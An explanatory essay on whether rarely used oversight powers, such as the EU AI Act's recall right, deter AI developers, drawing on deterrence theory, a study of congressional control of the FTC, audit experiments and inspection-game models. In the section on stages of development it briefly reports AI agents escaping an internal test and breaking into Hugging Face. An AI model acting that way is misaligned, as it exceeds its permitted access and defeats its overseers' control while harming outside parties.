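# Do unused oversight rights deter AI developers?

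## What is an unused oversight right, and who holds one over AI developers?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), has had the power to take an artificial intelligence model off the European market. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission "may request" that a company restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the 3 percent at more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

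The Commission has not yet recalled anything. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to two leading American developers.

We can learn little about whether a power like this works from the fact that it goes unused, because that can happen whether or not it deters companies. Suppose a company is about to release a model in Europe and its managers know that the safeguards against misuse are weak. If they think the Commission would find out and pull the model, it is cheaper to spend another month on the safeguards, and the Commission never has to act. If they think the Commission would never find out, or would avoid a dispute with Washington over an American company, they release the model as it is. If nothing then goes visibly wrong, the Commission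 again does nothing, and outsiders see no recall in either case.

### The terms

An *oversight right* is a legal or contractual power to inspect, veto, punish or stop what another party does. The *holder* is whoever may use it, such as a regulator, a company's board, a trust, a state or an electorate. The holder *exercises* the right by taking a step it permits, such as sending in inspectors, refusing a licence or dismissing a chief executive.

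Talking about using an oversight right does not count as exercising it. For example, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was only giving a reminder when he told reporters on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that it was new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

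An *unused right* is a right that is in force but that its holder has rarely or never exercised. This excludes proposed powers that are not yet law, which make up a good deal of what politicians discuss. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in a House committee in late November 2026.

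*Deterrence* means that a company complies because it expects the holder to exercise the right after a violation. If the company behaves well because its engineers care or its customers insist, the oversight right has not deterred it.

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview widely because, by the company's account, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government had the power to stop a wide release, so fear of a regulator using that power does not explain Anthropic's decision.

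A *credible threat* is one that the holder could carry out, and would find worthwhile to carry out, if the occasion arose. A threat may meet only one of these conditions. A regulator may be eager to act but lack the staff, skill, access or legal procedure that make up its *enforcement capacity*. Or it may have that capacity but judge that a recall would hurt the hospitals and businesses that rely on the model more than it would hurt the developer.

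Even a credible threat does nothing about a violation that the holder never hears of. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents to the Commission but that it had learnt of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

### Rights to know, to block, and to stop or punish

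Some oversight rights are rights *to know*. They let the holder demand documents, ask questions or conduct an *audit*, which is an examination of a firm's conduct by someone outside the team responsible for it. The EU's AI Act contains a milder and a stronger version of this right. Under the milder one, Article 91, the European Commission may ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

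The European Commission's *Article 92* goes further by letting the Commission test the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It may do this if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole.

A right *to block* operates before the firm acts, and its form determines what happens if the holder does nothing. If the firm needs approval, such as a licence, it has to wait for the holder to act. If the holder has only a veto, the firm can go ahead unless the holder objects. An approval requirement also makes detection easier, because the firm has to tell the holder what it plans to do.

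Bank supervisors have such rights. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes how they evaluate new products before launch and proposes that governments supervise AI developers in a similar way. Neither the EU nor the US federal government generally requires developers to get approval before releasing a model domestically.

A right *to stop or punish* applies after the firm has acted. A shutdown order or a recall ends the conduct, while a fine lets the firm continue if it is willing to pay. Dismissing a chief executive penalizes a person, who may care more about being dismissed than about any fine the company pays. To use any of these powers, the holder must first learn of the violation, through a right to know or by luck. The recall power in Article 93 is a right of this kind. A developer may put its model on the European market without asking permission, but the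 Commission may later make the developer withdraw it.

Distinguishing the kinds also makes the dispute about whether regulators should leave their powers unused somewhat less heated. Shortly before the Commission's new powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged it to use them early. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes their argument that the credibility of the whole regime "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Wills sees more merit in restraint, arguing that a government can build expertise, hold off on rigid rules for now, and intervene more forcefully if serious risks or evidence of wrongdoing emerge.

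The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The supervisors Wills has in mind constantly read internal documents and interview staff, and the power they hold in reserve is mainly the power to delay or forbid. So both sides could agree that a right to know needs regular use. They disagree about whether a right to punish can deter anyone if it goes unused.

### When a holder can act

A *frontier developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips. Over weeks or months, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve its predictions. The developer then trains the model further on graded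 answers and tasks to shape how it behaves, and staff test it during the process.

The company often then uses the model internally to write software or help with research on the next model. This is called *internal deployment*, and it may precede a public release or replace one. If the company releases the model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

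Each stage gives a holder a different opening:

- **Training.** A government could require a licence for any training run above a set amount of computation, as Just Security and Wills both suggest. The holder can then act before a dangerous model exists, though also before anyone knows whether the model will be dangerous.
- **Internal deployment.** Outsiders see the least here. Wills expects that supervisors with access to internal documents would learn of new capabilities that a company has not yet announced.
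- **Release.** A holder can test the model and refuse or delay its launch. Just Security favours a power to pause at this point, on the ground that it leaves training and testing alone.
- **After release.** The holder can order a recall, which works only while the company controls the weights. Once the weights are public, copies are beyond anyone's power to withdraw.

An oversight right that covers one stage may miss a violation at another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A power to take models off the market is poorly suited to such a case, and according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the AI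 Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts research activities, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but as drafted it might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents that occur outside structured testing.

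### Who holds what

At least five kinds of holder have some right over AI developers or over something developers need. The table shows these rights as of December 2026.

| Holder | Main rights | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Demand documents, test models, require a recall, impose fines | Know; stop or punish |
| US states | Require disclosures about frontier models (California now, New York from January 2027) | Mostly know |
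| US federal agencies | Require export licences; no general power to approve or shut down models | Block, for exports |
| Company boards and trusts | Refuse a release, dismiss the chief executive; some trusts appoint directors | All three |
| Voters | Elect officials; in some places, vote on data centres | Block, for buildings |

Just Security found in the spring that the California and New York laws require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do but do not empower regulators to halt a deployment. At the US federal level, Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it needed export licences for some of its models, the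 first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. If that is right, the federal government has already used one power over models, though that power covers exports and not domestic release.

Voters hold the most indirect rights. A *popular veto* is a vote, called by citizens' petition, that can strike down a decision already taken. American voters have no such vote on the release of a model, but they do vote on the data centres that house the chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 elections.

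Some oversight of AI developers rests only on a promise. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A signatory that turned the auditors away would break its promise and might get bad press, but nobody could use the accord to force it to let them in. The holder of a *legally enforceable* right can go to a court or an authority that will compel the firm to comply or penalise it.

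If a developer under scrutiny by the European Commission offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to make the offer binding by formal decision. The developer may prefer this to a recall, and the Commission gets an enforceable commitment without having to order a recall.

It also matters whether a holder has never used a right or has used it only in its mildest form. The Commission has now used its powers over AI models, but only in the mildest form. In late August 2026 its AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, sent developers its first formal questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary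 tool used before formal proceedings. One batch concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic received more questions about their incidents in the autumn, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* asks the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The requests show that the AI Office is active and knows which companies to contact. They are weaker evidence that the Commission would order a recall, because sending a letter carries little risk, while a recall could start a trade dispute with the United States.

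## How can a right that is never used change behaviour?

Managers deciding whether to release a model with weak safeguards in Europe have to work backwards from the last step. They first ask whether the Commission would pull the model if it knew the safeguards were weak. If it would, they ask how likely the Commission is to find out, and weigh that risk against what they would gain by releasing the model a month earlier.

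Carl Friedrich, a German-American political scientist, described this pattern in the 1930s and called it the *rule of anticipated reactions*. People adjust in advance to what they expect someone with power over them to do. *Man and His Government* (Friedrich, 1963) has a chapter on influence and this rule. Because of such adjustments, counting how often a power is used can understate its effect. If a legislature shelves a bill because the governor would veto it, the governor has prevailed without adding to the count of vetoes.

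### The deterrence condition

Friedrich's rule doesn't specify how strong a threat has to be. The economist Gary Becker supplied a way to work it out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated law enforcement as a problem of public spending. A government decides how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine how likely they are to catch and convict an offender. It also chooses the size and form of the punishment. A potential offender weighs the gain from the crime against the expected punishment, which is roughly the punishment multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a 1,000-dollar fine is an expected loss of 100 dollars.

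Becker's probability covers both discovery and conviction. For oversight rights, it helps to split it in two, because a regulator that never detects violations needs a different remedy from one that detects them but doesn't act. Let *p* be the probability that the holder of the right detects a violation, and *x* the probability that it acts on a detected violation. Let *g* be the firm's gain from the violation, and *S* its total loss if the holder exercises the right.

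A firm that complies gets neither the gain nor the loss, so its payoff is zero. A firm that violates gets *g*, and it loses *S* with probability *p* × *x*. Its expected payoff is therefore *g* − *p* × *x* × *S*. The firm complies if this is less than zero, which is to say if

*g* < *p* × *x* × *S*.

Suppose a firm would gain 10 from a violation and lose 100 from a sanction, and the holder detects half of all violations. If the managers think there is a 40 percent chance that the holder would act on a violation it detects, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100, or 20, and the firm complies. If they think the chance is only 10 percent, the expected loss is 5 and the firm violates. The law, the penalty and the inspectors are the same in both cases, and only the managers' opinion of the holder differs. The expected loss equals the gain when they put the chance at 20 percent, so the firm complies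 above that level and violates below it.

Because *p* and *x* multiply, a holder cannot always make up for poor detection by being more willing to act. If it detects only one violation in twenty, the expected loss is at most 5, even if the holder is certain to act. In this example, the holder must detect at least one violation in ten to deter the firm, however willing it is to act. A heavier penalty would help in theory, but it may also make the holder more reluctant to impose it.

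The loss *S* includes the forfeited gain. In the example, a firm that the holder catches gives up the 10 it made and loses another 90. A survey of the economics of crime on FindLaw, a legal reference site, models the offender's choice similarly. Someone who escapes conviction keeps the gain, and someone who is convicted loses it and pays a fine. The survey adds that in some versions of the model a convicted offender keeps part of the gain, which may fit AI developers better. A recall a year after release leaves the company with a year's revenue and whatever it learnt from its users, unless the holder can take those back through a fine. If the holder can take back only the gain, so that *S* equals *g*, a firm can expect to gain from a violation whenever it has any chance of getting away with it.

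The condition also assumes that managers care only about average outcomes. Managers who dislike risk will comply even when the expected loss is somewhat below the gain, while those who like risk may need a larger threat. The formula's main weakness, though, is that the firm has to guess *x*. It can estimate *g* from its own sales forecasts and read the maximum fine in the statute, but *x* depends on what other people would do in a situation that may never have arisen.

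### Why silence proves so little

If the managers put *x* at 0.4 and comply, the holder has nothing to respond to, so they never test their estimate. The holder may have lost its best staff or its political backing years ago, but the firm goes on complying because only a violation would reveal the change. Managers who underestimate *x* are more likely to discover their mistake. If they put *x* at 0.1 when it is really 0.4, they violate, and there is a one in five chance that they are sanctioned and revise their estimate.

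Unlike the firm, which knows why it complied, an outsider cannot tell whether an unused right deters every breach or has no effect because its holder would never find out about a breach or would never act on one. The same is true of the Commission's recall power.

A right of moderate strength should produce a steady trickle of sanctions, at least if there are many firms. Imagine a hundred firms whose gains from a violation range from 5 to 50, and which all face an expected loss of 20. The firms with less than 20 to gain comply. The rest violate, and the holder of the right catches and punishes about a fifth of them. If a large industry sees no sanctions at all, that suggests either that the threat outweighs even the largest gain or that the chance of a sanction is close to zero, but we can't tell which from the absence of sanctions alone. With only a handful of frontier developers, and European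 powers that are a few months old, an absence of sanctions is also consistent with a right of moderate strength.

### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

For much of the 1980s, American political scientists argued over whether the US Congress influenced regulatory agencies through powers it seldom seriously used. Congress can call the head of an agency to a hearing, cut the agency's budget or rewrite the law under which it operates. But hearings were rare, reviews of budgets and appointments were often perfunctory, and members sometimes knew little about what the agencies did. Many scholars concluded that Congress did not control the agencies.

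Weingast and Moran replied in their 1982 article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the same facts fit the opposite theory. Congress might control agencies by rewarding cooperative ones with larger budgets, by influencing appointments well before the confirmation hearing, and by having its staff keep informal watch. Public hearings would then be a punishment reserved for agencies that got out of hand. They called this punishment the "club behind the door", and Congress has to use it less often the better it works.

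To find out which theory was right, they needed evidence other than the number of hearings. They asked whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, chose cases in line with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gave each senator. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues, so they were a reasonable proxy.

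Their estimates covered 1964 to 1976. In years when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer protection law. It brought a smaller share under older laws on fur, wool and textile labels and under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) made the argument at greater length and again found that Congress systematically influenced the agency.

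This also suggests another explanation for the episode that had made the FTC notorious. During the 1970s the agency acted against oil companies, cereal makers, used-car dealers, undertakers and companies that advertised to children. In 1979 Congress harshly criticised the agency in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the rules on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. The popular explanation was that Congress had finally reined in an agency that was out of control.

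Weingast and Moran point out that, as late as 1977, Congress had been complaining that the FTC made rules too slowly. The subcommittee had changed, shrinking after the 1976 election from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average liberal rating fell by 31 points, from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell by only 8. The FTC still had many proceedings under way that the old members had encouraged, and could not drop them immediately. Its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the parent committee and had helped write the laws the FTC was now enforcing.

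So Congress did use its power once the FTC was out of step with its overseers. A later commentary from AIER, an American economic research institute, compares Congress's power to rewrite an agency's statute with a nuclear weapon, and says that after the clash, legislation directed the FTC's budget and activities in minute detail.

Terry Moe, another political scientist, criticized this reading in 1987. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a set of study notes on his article, he objected that the theory assumes congressional control and then illustrates how it might work, which shows that control is possible but gives no reason to expect it. He also thought the theory paid too much attention to Congress and too little to the other institutions that influence agencies, and he disputed the evidence from the FTC.

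Moe's objection has force even if every number in the study is right. An agency and a subcommittee may move together because both respond to the same public mood, and the consumer movement was strong in those years. They may also agree because Congress helped choose the agency's leaders. Pertschuk hardly needed the threat of a hearing to pursue consumer cases. Weingast and Moran reasonably count influence over appointments as control, but it is not deterrence, because a chairman who shares his overseers' views would act the same way if they had no power to punish him. The study makes it hard to believe that the FTC ignored Congress, but it does not show how much of the agency's cooperation came from fear of punishment.

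### What distinguishes a working threat from a dead right?

The most direct evidence is a violation that the holder knew about but did not act on. One such case should lower the estimate of *x*, and a series of them suggests that the holder will not use the right. But the right must clearly cover the case. The break-in at Hugging Face is a poor test because the Commission may have held back more from doubt that the AI Act applies than from unwillingness to act.

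An absence of known violations is much weaker evidence, because the holder of the right may be bad at finding them. It becomes informative only if someone else measures developers' conduct. For instance, a researcher could test released models independently and compare the results with what the Commission had been told or had discovered itself.

Researchers can also study sudden changes in how credible a threat is. A court may limit a regulator's powers, an election may replace the people who hold them, or a budget cut may eliminate its inspectors. If firms then behave differently although the right itself has not changed, they were probably paying attention to the threat. The cause of the change must be unrelated to the firms' behaviour. If the regulator hired more inspectors because violations were rising, for example, inspectors would appear to increase violations. The 1976 election came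 close to meeting this condition, since voters replaced much of the subcommittee for reasons that had little to do with the FTC. But the agency's failure to adjust shows that an organisation may be slow to notice that its overseers have changed, or slow to act on it.

Researchers can also compare places that have a right with similar places that lack it. They study popular vetoes this way, and might judge a power to close dangerous mines the same way. But places rarely adopt such rights at random. A state that lets citizens strike down laws may already have more cautious legislators or more restless voters.

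### Experiments with announced audits

Randomised experiments remove that difficulty. Researchers in Denmark and Indonesia announced audits to some people and not to others, and measured how both groups behaved before the auditors arrived. The experiments can show whether a threat changes conduct before anyone carries it out. Neither tested a strictly unused right, because the Danish tax authority and the Indonesian audit agency both carried out audits routinely.

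*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves, so the researchers could separate the effect of a threat from the effect of having been audited.

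The letters led people to declare more of the income that they reported themselves, such as earnings from self-employment, but had no effect on income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the authority. The first year's audits help to explain the difference. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties reported, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. In the deterrence condition, *p* was already near one for a salary, so a letter could raise it only slightly, but it could raise *p* much more for self-reported income.

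The comparison suggests that the holder of an oversight right may need to make fewer threats if it has an independent source of information. It is weaker evidence about how long a threat's effect lasts, or how a threat would work on a large company. A taxpayer who receives a personal letter about this year's return faces a far more definite threat than a developer who reads in a statute that the Commission may request a recall. The letters also changed how likely taxpayers thought an audit was, while there was little doubt that the authority would act on what it found.

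*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) examines a less impressive holder of the right. The experiment covered 608 Javanese villages that were about to build a gravel road with money from a national development programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by inflating the quantities on receipts or by charging for work that neighbours had done for free.

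Ordinarily, a village had about a 4 percent chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Olken raised this to essentially 100 percent in 283 randomly chosen villages. Officials in those villages learnt of the coming audit at a meeting before construction began, and the agency confirmed it by letter about two months later. He assigned all study villages in a subdistrict to the same group, because officials who heard that auditors were visiting the next village might have worried about a visit to their own.

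After the roads were finished, but before the final audits, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the true cost of each road with the villagers' accounts. The share of spending on the main items that was missing was 27.7 percent in villages without the announcement and 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit.

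The drop of about 8 percentage points is large, but the evidence for it varies in strength between analyses. For the roads alone, the simplest comparison falls just short of statistical significance. When Olken compares only villages within the same geographical and programme groupings, the effect shrinks to 4.8 points and can't be distinguished from chance. The estimate is more stable, at about 9 points, when he includes related works such as culverts and retaining walls. The absolute levels are also uncertain because some sand and gravel is always lost, even in honest construction. Olken built four short test roads to estimate how much.

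To prove that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each treated subdistrict during construction. Olken found no significant difference between those villages and the ones not yet audited, and he concludes that the threat itself reduced the theft. That is a reasonable reading, although with so few early audits, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. News also travels quickly between neighbouring villages, so officials who had not met the auditors may well have heard about them. The experiment therefore supports an announcement backed by a visible demonstration, but it does not show whether the announcement would have worked without one.

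The threat worked even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and officials could lose face, future funding or the next election. In an earlier version of the study, Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6 percent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. That fits the deterrence condition, since these officials had more to lose.

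About a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain auditors would come. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such findings are suspicious but don't prove theft, so an audit rate of 100 percent does not make *p* equal to 1. Likewise, a regulator that gains access to an AI developer still has to find evidence that will support a sanction.

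Some misconduct also shifted to areas the auditors did not check. They examined accounts and construction but not family ties, and in the audited villages more of the jobs went to relatives of the project's officials. Olken suggests that hiring relatives may have replaced some of the theft, but he allows that officials facing an audit might also have wanted workers they could trust.

The audits may have weakened scrutiny by villagers too. Olken had also tried to involve ordinary villagers more by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, along with anonymous comment forms in some villages. On average this did little to reduce missing spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on the same experiment and found that citizen participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages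 where no audit was due, but not where one was. They argue that people put less effort into watching their officials when they expect a credible outside auditor to do it.

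## When would the holder carry out the threat?

The Javanese auditors visited every village on their list because Olken's experiment required it. A regulator usually has to decide for itself whether another audit is worth the money. If fear of an audit makes every firm comply, the auditors find no violations and may conclude that the audits were unnecessary. But if the audits stop, the firms have less to fear.

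Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*. Tsebelis (1989) used it in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* to explain what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed risk. A driver makes this mistake if she treats her chance of being stopped by the police as fixed, because the police decide where to patrol partly by how many drivers speed.

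### The inspection game step by step

Suppose an audit costs the inspector *k* = 1. As in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector can miss a violation. If the firm has committed one, the audit finds it with probability *d* = 0.5. Catching a violation is worth *B* = 20 to the inspector, in fines, harm prevented or credit with the public. As before, the firm gains *g* = 10 from a violation and loses *S* = 100 if punished. For now, assume the inspector punishes every violation it finds, so *x* = 1.

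If the firm always complies, an audit costs 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector stops auditing. The firm can then violate and gain 10 without risk. Once it does, an audit brings in 0.5 × 20, or 10, at a cost of 1, so the inspector audits every time. A violation then carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 100, or 50, so the firm goes back to complying and the audits again find nothing.

The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. The inspector has no reason to audit more or less when the expected catch just covers the cost of an audit:

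violation rate × *d* × *B* = *k*, so the violation rate is *k*/(*dB*) = 1/(0.5 × 20) = 10 percent.

The firm is indifferent when its expected loss equals its gain:

audit rate × *d* × *S* = *g*, so the audit rate is *g*/(*dS*) = 10/(0.5 × 100) = 20 percent.

Nobody has to choose at random for this to happen. In an industry of 1,000 firms, 100 might violate in a given year while the inspector audits 200. About 20 of the audited firms are violators, and the audits catch 10 of them. Those 10 catches are worth 200 to the inspector, which equals the cost of the 200 audits. Together, the violators gain 1,000 from violating and lose 1,000 in penalties. Ninety violations go undetected, and the inspector reports 190 audits that found no violation.

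### The paradox of penalties

If the legislature doubles the penalty, so that *S* is 200, the audit rate falls to 10/(0.5 × 200), or 10 percent. The violation rate stays at 10 percent because *S* does not appear in its formula. The heavier penalty deters firms at first, but as violations become rarer, audits are no longer worth their cost, and the inspector cuts them back until firms are as tempted to violate as they were before. The public saves the cost of 100 audits, but compliance does not improve.

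To reduce violations in this model, the legislature has to change the inspector's incentives. If it halves the cost of an audit or doubles the reward for catching a violation, the violation rate falls to 5 percent. If audits catch every violation (*d* = 1), violations and audits both fall by half.

Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same result with two other models, one in which police and public each lack information about the other and one in which they have more options. But *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, objects that the paradox requires the two sides' payoffs to be independent, and they are not. For example, if a tax office keeps the fines it collects, a heavier fine also makes catching an evader more valuable to the office. If *S* and *B* both double, violations fall to 5 percent.

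The paradox also assumes that both sides calculate well. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated citizens and inspectors who simply copy more successful peers. In a finite population, one type of behaviour eventually dies out by chance, and high penalties made crime more likely to be the one that did. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also suppressed it, while moderate ones suppressed it least. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty no longer mattered, and crime that started out rare became universal. The simulations show that the paradox depends on how people adjust, but they provide little direct evidence about AI developers, because a few developers under a single regulator hardly resemble a crowd of imitators.

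### What people do in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the paradox on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, for 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points per theft and, if caught, lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. The theory predicted that people would steal half the time under either penalty, and that inspectors would inspect 83 percent of the time under the lighter penalty and 20 percent under the heavier one.

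Inspections fell, but by much less than predicted, and theft fell too. In the sessions that began with the light penalty, people typically stole 54 to 66 percent of the time before the penalty rose and 33 to 46 percent afterward. Typical inspection rates were 48 to 56 percent before the increase and 31 to 40 percent afterward. Rauhut and Junker conclude that heavier penalties deter because people are imperfect strategists. The inspectors did not cut back as far as they should have, so thieves still had reason to fear being caught.

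The experiment is a limited guide to regulators because its inspectors learnt after each round whether the person assigned to them had stolen, even if they had not inspected. Real regulators often do not learn about violations they did not look for.

The evidence on the paradox is mixed. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) also tested whether heavier punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged, and *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) describes that earlier experiment as confirming the prediction. The 2015 experiment, with 200 subjects, changed the inspectors' rewards instead. Stronger rewards reduced crime, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which it does not predict. For someone designing an oversight right, the finding on rewards is more useful than the findings on punishment, because theory and experiment agree that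 rewarding inspectors reduces violations but disagree about heavier penalties.

Firms may also not notice how hard the inspectors are working. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three, in which one person could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That person knew the penalty but had to guess the chance of detection. Another member of the group had chosen that chance, and a higher one cost more. When a participant had chosen the penalty, heavier penalties came with more detection, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. This did not happen when a computer drew the penalty at random.

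The potential takers did not notice this and, on average, expected about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty. There is little evidence on the heaviest penalty, which participants chose in only 4 of the 151 groups that could choose. Still, the result suggests that a legislature should not expect managers to infer from a larger maximum fine that an audit is more likely.

### Announcing the audits in advance

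An inspector can do better if it fixes its audit rate in advance and firms believe it will keep to that rate. Suppose it announces that it will audit 21 percent of firms. The expected loss from a violation is then 0.21 × 0.5 × 100, or 10.5, which is more than the gain of 10, so all the firms comply. Among 1,000 firms, the inspector carries out 210 audits instead of 200 and prevents 100 violations. The audits no longer catch violations to offset their cost, but they are still worthwhile if violations do much harm to the public.

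*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on work by the mathematician Michael Maschler, proves a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. The inspector commits to a random schedule, drawn by a device whose odds the inspected party can check. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, but once they run out, it violates the rules whenever it can profit from doing so. A regulator that spends its whole audit budget for the year by September would have this problem for the remaining months, at least if firms can count its visits.

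A year later, the 210 audits have found nothing. Firms decide how to behave before the auditors set out, so cancelling the next visit saves money and appears to do no harm, which the finance ministry will probably notice too. If firms expect the inspector to cancel, they stop believing the announcement, and the violation rate returns to 10 percent.

The inspector therefore needs a commitment that is hard to reverse. A statute could require a minimum number of audits, or a public lottery could select the firms. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model an auditor whose policy is fixed and known in advance. They consider this realistic where the policy is published or set by an institution, as with statutory checks of credentials. They also cap the penalty, since statutes or limited liability usually cap what a firm can lose. With a cap, auditing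 more often does not always deter violations. If a firm would gain 60 from a violation and could lose at most 100, the inspector in our example would have to audit it 120 percent of the time, which is impossible.

Another solution is to pay auditors differently. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*) encountered the inspection game when they trained one AI model to write programs and another to check them. Heavier penalties for the programmer reduced the checker's incentive to check, so the researchers had a third program keep adjusting both models' rewards. A legislature can't adjust a regulator's incentives that often, but it can pay auditors for completing audits whether or not they find anything.

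### When the sanction hurts the holder

Even if an audit is guaranteed, the holder still has to decide what to do about any violation it finds. The analysis so far has assumed that the inspector punishes every violation. That is plausible when the punishment is a parking fine, but less so when it is a recall that disrupts hospitals or starts a trade dispute. Punishment can't undo a violation that has already happened, though it may protect the holder's reputation or prevent further harm.

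Suppose carrying out the sanction costs the holder 12. A catch is then worth only 8 instead of 20, and the violation rate in the inspection game rises from 10 to 25 percent. If the cost exceeds 18, an audit is not worthwhile even when every firm is violating, because half the audits miss the violation and the other half gain the holder less than 2 each. If the cost exceeds 20, the holder would rather ignore a violation than punish it, even if someone reported it for free.

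A harsher sanction can therefore deter less. With *p* = 0.5, *x* = 0.4 and *S* = 100, the firm's expected loss is 20. If the legislature raises the penalty to 500 and the holder becomes so reluctant to impose it that *x* drops to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 12.5. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found this kind of reluctance in the laboratory. People playing judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go.

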